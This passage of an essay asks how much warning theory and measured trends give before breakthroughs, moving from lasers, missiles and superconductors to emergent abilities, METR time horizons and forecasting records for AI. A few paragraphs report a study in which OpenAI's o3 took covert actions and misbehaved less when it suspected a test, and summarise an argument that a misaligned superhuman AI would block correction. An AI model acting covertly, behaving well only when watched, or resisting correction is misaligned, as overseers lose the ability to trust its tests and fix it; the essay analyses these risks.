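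Yudkowsky anticipates part of this objection. He accepts that somebody may have made accurate forecasts, but doubts that anyone could have picked them out from the others at the time. His doubt is too pessimistic about Wells, who gave reasons for his forecast, although a range of nearly fifty years would not have helped anyone plan. The three remarks show that leading experts can be badly wrong shortly before a breakthrough, but they can't show that this happens "very often", especially as two of the remarks concern the same technology.

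### Korzekwa's patterns

Korzekwa looked for patterns across more technologies, many of them from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of sudden jumps in progress. The first pattern, that new technologies usually start out almost useless, also holds for many technologies besides the laser. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a few dozen words and failed after three weeks. Builders who want to reach a milestone first will sacrifice other qualities to do so. For example, the first crew to fly the Atlantic non-stop used a converted bomber and crash-landed in Ireland.

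Improvement then tends to speed up. Sailing ships took about 300 years to double their average speed across the Atlantic, steamships took about 50, and aircraft doubled it twice in under 40. The brightest artificial light doubled in intensity about every ten years between 1800 and 1945. After the first laser, it doubled every six months for more than fifteen years, and surgeons were using lasers on eyes within eighteen months of that first laser. If this pattern holds, people may have only a few years' warning between a poor first version and a good one. Computer chips are a counterexample, because their progress stayed smooth even when the underlying technology changed.

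Korzekwa also finds that lesser-known advances usually come shortly before a famous one, though this pattern is weaker. For example, doctors were treating syphilis with Salvarsan before they had penicillin. The earlier advance need not lead directly to the later one, as with Savery's pump and Newcomen's engine. And since technology in general was speeding up between 1700 and 1950, almost any invention from that period would follow a burst of progress.

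The last pattern is that experts disagree about what will work until somebody does it. The team behind the first Atlantic cable disagreed about how signals travel along a very long wire, and the dispute contributed to the cable's failure. Korzekwa distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from a lack of understanding. Researchers argued about whether penicillin was stable, whether it would dissolve and how well it would treat patients, but not about whether the mould made a substance that killed bacteria. They "mostly knew what they didn't know". A field like that can at least list its open questions. Aviation in 1903 fits less well, since most designers had not realised that their main problem was control.

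These patterns are tentative. Korzekwa did not check them rigorously, and the technologies came to attention mainly because somebody thought they might involve a sudden jump. He puts the chance that at least one of the four patterns is mostly wrong at roughly 50 per cent. He trusts some more than others, but if all four were equally reliable and independent, each would have about an 84 per cent chance of being broadly right (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5).

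### How often did progress jump?

A measured trend gives good warning only if progress keeps to it. AI Impacts tested this by comparing each new record with the value expected from the earlier trend. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. If a new machine reaches 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, which counts as a jump of 95 years.

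The team studied 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, bridge spans, explosives and chess programs. They called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record fell well outside it.

| | Jumps of at least 10 years | Jumps of at least 100 years | Robust jumps of at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Share of the 38 trends with at least one | 53% | 39% | 32% |

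The 14 jumps in the last column came from ten events, including an Egyptian pyramid, the first two Atlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the atomic bomb. On average, a trend had about a one in a thousand chance of such a jump in any year, and these jumps made up 14 per cent of all progress.

These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the team chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* takes a rougher look at 50 technologies, chosen with less regard to whether they contained jumps, and finds 12 with a big one. Its author guesses that a third of these would pass the stricter test, which would make 4 in 50, or 8 per cent. One reader replied that even this might be too high. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, since one covers trends and the other whole technologies, but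 the difference suggests how much the choice of cases matters.

The jumps were also concentrated in product features, such as size, rather than in how well a product did its main job. Sixteen trends in features had 32 of the 39 jumps of at least a hundred years, while the six trends in main-job performance had none. For example, the *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The two trends in AI, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had no jump of even ten years.

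A sudden jump in a record can also follow years of steady progress that the record doesn't show. The Wright Flyer was about as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909 but could not cross an ocean. Aircraft gained speed and range for sixteen years without affecting the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing, and by the time they could fly the 1,600 miles needed to cross, they were about four times as fast as any ship. The jump would have surprised only people who hadn't been following aircraft.

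### What theory could and could not tell people

Theory sometimes gave people false confidence that something was impossible. In 1888 Joseph Le Conte, a professor at the University of California, reasoned that no flying animal weighs much more than 50 pounds, that no machine could be as efficient as an animal, and that a flying machine with its engine and operator would weigh at least 300 pounds. He concluded that such a machine was physically impossible. His figures for animals were reasonable, but engines turned out to deliver far more power for their weight than muscles do.

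High-temperature superconductors surprised people even though there was already a good theory of superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. In 1957 three physicists explained why this happens, in work that won a Nobel Prize, and many people thought their theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that reached roughly that limit, and the next year another passed 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The theory correctly explained the materials already known, but it did not cover every material that could superconduct.

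Theory gave the most useful warning when it set a threshold and a trend showed how fast engineers were approaching it. Grace gives the example of the intercontinental missile. A missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so its range determines how fast it must travel. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees with speed v travels a distance of v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. To cover 1,600 miles, or 2,575 kilometres, it needs:

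v = √(9.81 × 2,575,000) ≈ 5,000 metres per second

A missile able to cross the Atlantic has to travel at nearly 7,000 knots over the ground. The fastest aircraft in the study's record of Atlantic crossings had managed 288 knots, in 1945, so the first such missile had to break the record by a factor of more than twenty. Anyone who saw rockets improving faster than aircraft could have expected this jump before the Soviet Union tested such a missile in August 1957.

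Theory rarely indicated when a breakthrough would happen. More often, it showed only that one was possible. The first satellite came 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation, and the first atomic bomb five years after Frisch and Peierls's memorandum. The laser came 43 years after Einstein described stimulated emission, but only two years after Townes and Schawlow explained how to use it to amplify light. No one could have predicted these waits from the equations alone, because the dates also depended on money, materials, war and whether anyone decided to try.

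## How much warning will theory give before transformative AI?

People who apply the history of technology to AI often argue that theory will give little warning of transformative AI. They reason that working machines tend to come before the theories that explain them and that engineers build AI by trial and error, so an explanatory theory of AI will arrive after transformative AI. Some also conclude that people will get little warning of any kind.

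The rule at the start of this argument is too general. Whether capability or theory came first has depended on how much a test costs and how many designs work, so we can't infer the order for neural networks from the history of steam. The claim about trial and error is mostly right, but it is weakest for the largest models, where theory already helps engineers choose the learning rate.

A comparison of target dates makes a better case for capability coming first than steam engines do, because it concerns AI itself. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues hoped that researchers would solve the main open problems of deep learning theory within a decade, or by about 2036. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the goal for an automated AI researcher. If both schedules held, the automated researcher would arrive about eight years before the theory. However, both dates are ambitions,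 and an automated researcher would not by itself amount to transformative AI.

Even so, the amount of warning depends on whether a theory, finished or not, contains a result that people can use to anticipate a capability. A theory that arrives late could therefore still give some notice while it is being developed. The 1957 theory of superconductors came early and was correct, but it did not prepare anyone for the ceramic superconductors of 1986. A few lines of mechanics and a trend in rocket speeds, however, were enough to expect the intercontinental missile.

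### What a useful theory would contain

Past theories have given three kinds of result that would help warn of transformative AI. Frisch and Peierls calculated a threshold, the mass of uranium above which a chain reaction grows. Carnot found a limit on the work an engine can get from heat. The theory of aircraft stability shows that a plane pitches out of control if its weight sits too far back, a condition a designer can check before anyone flies.

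Nobody has derived such a threshold or condition for AI. A threshold might be the value of some measurable property above which a model could run a research programme without people. A condition might specify which kinds of training produce a model that behaves well only while someone is watching.

Some ceilings exist, but they are too high to be informative. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per arithmetic operation. Even if every operation erased a thousand bits, the chip would use about 240,000 times the minimum. Landauer's limit also applies only to energy, so it can't be used to predict what a program could do with a given amount of it.

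Scaling laws predict much more precisely, but they predict only the average loss over all the tokens in a text. Suppose that a dangerous ability affects one token in 10,000. A small model gives the right token there a probability of 1 per cent, and a larger one gives it 90 per cent. The larger model has gained the ability, but the average loss has fallen by only:

ln(0.90/0.01)/10,000 ≈ 0.00045

The original and corrected Chinchilla formulas predict losses that differ by about 0.03, which is more than sixty times the change in loss from the new ability, so nobody could see the ability in the loss curve.

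A low loss is also a poor guide to general ability. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse than even small language models at guessing the next token in ordinary text, yet those models could do hardly any of the work that the people did for a living. Nobody knows what a model close to the lowest possible loss could do.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. On one set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored near zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. If abilities really arrive this suddenly, testing smaller models gives no warning of them.

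Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. They found that over 92 per cent of the reported cases on a large collection of tests used one of two all-or-nothing scores. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

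| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left-hand column can rise steadily while the right-hand column stays near zero and then climbs. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit, most of the jumps they examined became smooth curves.

This explains the graphs well, but it only partly answers the worry about warning. A computer program or weapon that is 80 per cent right is of little use to someone who needs it to work. The smooth curve gives warning only if somebody measures it beforehand and knows how many steps the ability takes. If it takes 100 steps instead of ten, a model must get each step right 99.3 per cent of the time to succeed half the time.

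In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues predicted when models would acquire an ability by giving smaller models extra training on the task. The extra training made the ability appear at a smaller size than usual, and they used this shift to estimate when it would appear without the extra training. In the best cases, the method worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power. In the early 2020s, companies increased the computing power used to train their leading models by about that factor each year, so the method gave roughly a year's notice at best, and only for abilities that someone had thought to test.

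Some jumps are real, though, and not a product of the scoring. A small network learning a kind of clock arithmetic first memorises its examples, and much later it abruptly begins to answer new ones correctly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed such a network and found that it had been building a general method out of sines and cosines well before its score on new examples rose. Measuring that progress would have given early warning, but the team knew what to measure only because they had already studied the finished network.

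### Where the time-horizon trend leads

The best-known alternative to a theory is a trend published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The trend tracks each system's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on each task, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to each system's success rate as the tasks get longer to find where it crosses 50 per cent. The horizon measures how hard a task is rather than how long the system runs, and AI systems usually finish several times faster than people.

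In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours, with a doubling about every 3.6 months. A working month is about 167 hours, so the trend reaches it after:

log₂(167/27) × 3.6 ≈ 2.63 × 3.6 ≈ 9.5 months

That is early September 2027. The date shifts by months when the assumptions change:

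| Assumption | Months from November 2026 | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | 9.5 | September 2027 |
| True horizon is 62 hours | 5.1 | April 2027 |
| True horizon is 12 hours | 13.8 | January 2028 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 18.4 | June 2028 |
| 80 per cent success, starting from 6 hours at the end of 2026 | 18.6 | June 2028 |

The figures of 62 and 12 hours come from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which reanalysed METR's earlier data. Skilled people differ in how fast they work, and a systematic error as large as that variation would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. It would hardly affect the doubling time, which stayed within 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. METR's older estimate of the doubling time was seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from earlier in 2026, predicted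 a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already spending much of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In November the horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year, so the slowdown had not come.

### What the date leaves out

A system with a one-month horizon would not be able to do every month of work in every job. METR likens its human completion times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project. Its older tasks came mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program could score them. AI agents did worse on messier work.

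METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found a similar divide in an earlier study of whether progress had sped up. The three measures that showed acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check a model's answers and reward correct ones during training.

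Records from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in October, OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of the harder coding tasks for running models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that, at 80 per cent success, METR's trend implies time horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figures do for the same models, and 41 times longer than Google's do. OpenAI's figures give a horizon of about 12 minutes.

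Naam is right that the benchmark overstates what the agents can do at work, but the factor of 33 exaggerates the difference. Some real requests are vague, lack necessary information or cannot be done at all. If 15 per cent of them are impossible, an agent has to complete 94 per cent of the rest to score 80 per cent overall. At 50 per cent success this matters less. A success rate of 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours suggests a horizon of roughly two or three hours, so METR's 27 is about ten times too long as a description of OpenAI's daily work. If that tenfold gap stayed constant, real work would trail the benchmark by:

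log₂(10) × 3.6 ≈ 12 months

Naam thinks the gap is widening, in which case the delay would grow as well.

The time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has equal-sized units, as the Celsius scale does. A straight line on a time-horizon chart might hide a slowdown or a speed-up in ability.

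The most serious gap is that no theory connects a horizon of 167 hours, or one month of work, with any particular consequence. A month is only a convenient round number, unlike the speed a missile needs to cross an ocean, which was a meaningful target. Systems might transform research once they can complete week-long tasks, or still need constant help when they can complete year-long ones.

### How the forecasters did

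People had these trends to hand and still mostly expected too little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own:

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
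| METR's horizon at 80 per cent success (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics (survey of AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among the least accurate. AI researchers did better on most questions, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd in effect advises allowing six to eighteen months for what the leaders said would happen in six.

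Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one. He also read benchmark scores as if equal gains in percentage points were equal amounts of progress. A model that goes from 2 to 4 per cent has doubled its successes, and two more doublings take it to 16 per cent.

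The mathematics forecast is the most instructive about advance warning. At the end of 2025, models scored 40 per cent on FrontierMath. Nine months later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which a foundation had offered a million dollars each. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries. The public could see the score rising but had no way to know what it implied for a different kind of task, which is when a theory would have been most useful.

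Some forecasts were better than they first looked. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). November's figure of 27 hours is close to the forecast. But the March estimate had a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR had changed the tasks by November, so neither figure shows much about the forecast's accuracy.

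Others expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, depicted AI automating its own development and reaching superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, found that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the scenario's final stage would fall between late 2027 and the middle of 2029.

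### Can testing make AI safe without a theory?

People who build AI often answer that engineers have made many technologies safe by testing them and fixing what went wrong. LeCun has cited jet engines, which became reliable through decades of refinement. An older example is steamboat boilers, which exploded so often that in 1852 the US Congress required inspectors to test each one every year by filling it with water and pumping it to one and a half times its working pressure. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler split or leaked during the test without exploding. Inspectors needed no theory of how iron cracks, and explosions became rarer, though they did not stop.

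The method depends on tests that resemble real use. Before the Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, its makers pumped a section of the cabin to twice its working pressure to prove its strength. They later used the same section to test for metal fatigue, and it survived about 18,000 simulated flights. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air after 1,290 and about 900 flights, killing 56 people. The pressure test had stretched the metal around the test section's window corners, which made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in a new aircraft. Investigators found the weakness by testing a whole Comet in a water tank, and later airliners were safer as a result. Testing worked in the end because the failures were limited and engineers could study the wreckage.

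Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this will not be possible with AI. Developers grow an AI system through training and do not design its goals, so they cannot read those goals from its weights. They can correct a weak system that misbehaves. A system much more capable than its makers would differ from everything they had tested, and if its goals were wrong, it would prevent them from trying again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the field today to alchemy, doubt that alchemists could succeed on the first try, and want governments to stop the work.

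If a failure really would be final, this follows because nothing saved by trial and error could make up for it. But the history of technology cannot establish that a failure would be final, because no boiler or airliner could act against the people inspecting it. Evidence about AI is more relevant. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The trained model also remarked more often that it might be in a test, and it misbehaved less when it did, so some of the improvement may disappear outside the laboratory. The Comet had a similar problem, but this one is worse because a model, unlike a sheet of aluminium, may be able to recognise a test.

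Incomplete theory may be enough. Fermi's team could not calculate the first reactor's behaviour from basic principles, but they knew to watch the ratio of neutrons in one generation to those in the generation before, and that roughly 0.7 per cent of neutrons come out seconds or minutes late. While the ratio stays below about 1.007, the reaction needs these late neutrons to grow, so it grows slowly enough for people to control. Fermi let the ratio reach about 1.0006, and the power doubled about every two minutes. A little beyond 1.007, it could have doubled in a fraction of a second.

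So partial theory and careful tests were enough for a dangerous first attempt, because Fermi's team knew from the theory what to measure and how close was too close. AI developers can run as many small experiments as the team did, but they have no equivalent of the neutron ratio. Simon and colleagues hope that a theory of deep learning will supply one. They expect it to identify the variables that matter in large models and to support interpretability, which means working out what a trained network is doing internally. They write that "it is difficult to regulate a technology that we cannot clearly describe". Drug regulators do approve medicines whose mechanism is unknown, but only because the medicines can be tested in trials that limit any harm.

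They openly acknowledge that their programme favours accurate predictions of average behaviour over guarantees about the worst case, which is a limitation here. Fermi could rely on an average, the reactor's neutron ratio, because neutrons are so numerous and so alike, but a rare, harmful action by an AI system may not show up in any average. The theory would help most if it led to better measures of particular abilities, such as the one Nanda's team found for clock arithmetic.

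### Will institutions provide the notice?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. In that case, they would ask how to make the trials faster. They consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the basis of this view in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which classes AI with electricity and the internet.

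A delay between invention and widespread effects would lengthen the warning considerably. Transformative AI, as defined here, must change society, not just exist in a laboratory, and steam power did little for British productivity until more than a century after Newcomen's engine. Forecasts about AI fit this pattern so far. Todd and most other forecasters underestimated the technology but correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

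But slow adoption gives less protection when people can use AI without waiting for an institution. A criminal with a capable model needs no regulator's approval. AI companies can also adopt their own systems almost immediately, so AI research is where change is most likely to get ahead of everyone else. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and have begun testing it. In the team's first trials, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues see "a growing chasm" between work a computer can check and open-ended work. Hong (2026) similarly found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

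### When AI does the research

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) infers from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic that AI labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress there. Davidson describes a feedback loop in which better models do more research, which produces better models. Whether the loop accelerates depends on whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips to run experiments on. A doubling rules out the view that chips already prevent any large gain, but Davidson thinks they could still become the limit later.

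Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That may be a good reason, and Szilard kept his patent secret for a similar one, but it means the best-informed people can have much more warning than the public. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and points out that OpenAI has published more.

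AI can speed up theory as well. OpenAI hopes that an automated researcher will also work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. But speeding up theory and capability equally would not change which comes first. Suppose that at today's pace transformative AI were six years away and a useful theory ten. If AI doubled the speed of both, they would take three years and five. Theory would come first only if AI accelerated it more than about 1.7 times as much as capability. If instead theory were six years away and transformative AI ten, doubling the speed of both would cut the warning from four years to two.

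Theory may have an advantage where it consists of proofs, because computers can check proofs and AI training works best on answers that computers can check. But a computer can now certify a proof as correct before anyone knows why the result is true. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accept that AI can now solve major problems. They object that AI companies treat solutions as the goal, when solutions are only a proxy for understanding.

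A proof that nobody has read could still be useful for safety. A regulator could rely on a checked theorem that models of a certain kind cannot acquire a certain ability, much as doctors relied on aspirin before anyone knew its mechanism. People would still have to understand the theorem's assumptions and know whether real models met them. They would also need a mathematical definition of the ability, and nobody has one for deception or for running a research programme. Until someone writes such definitions, faster proofs will add little to the warning theory can give.
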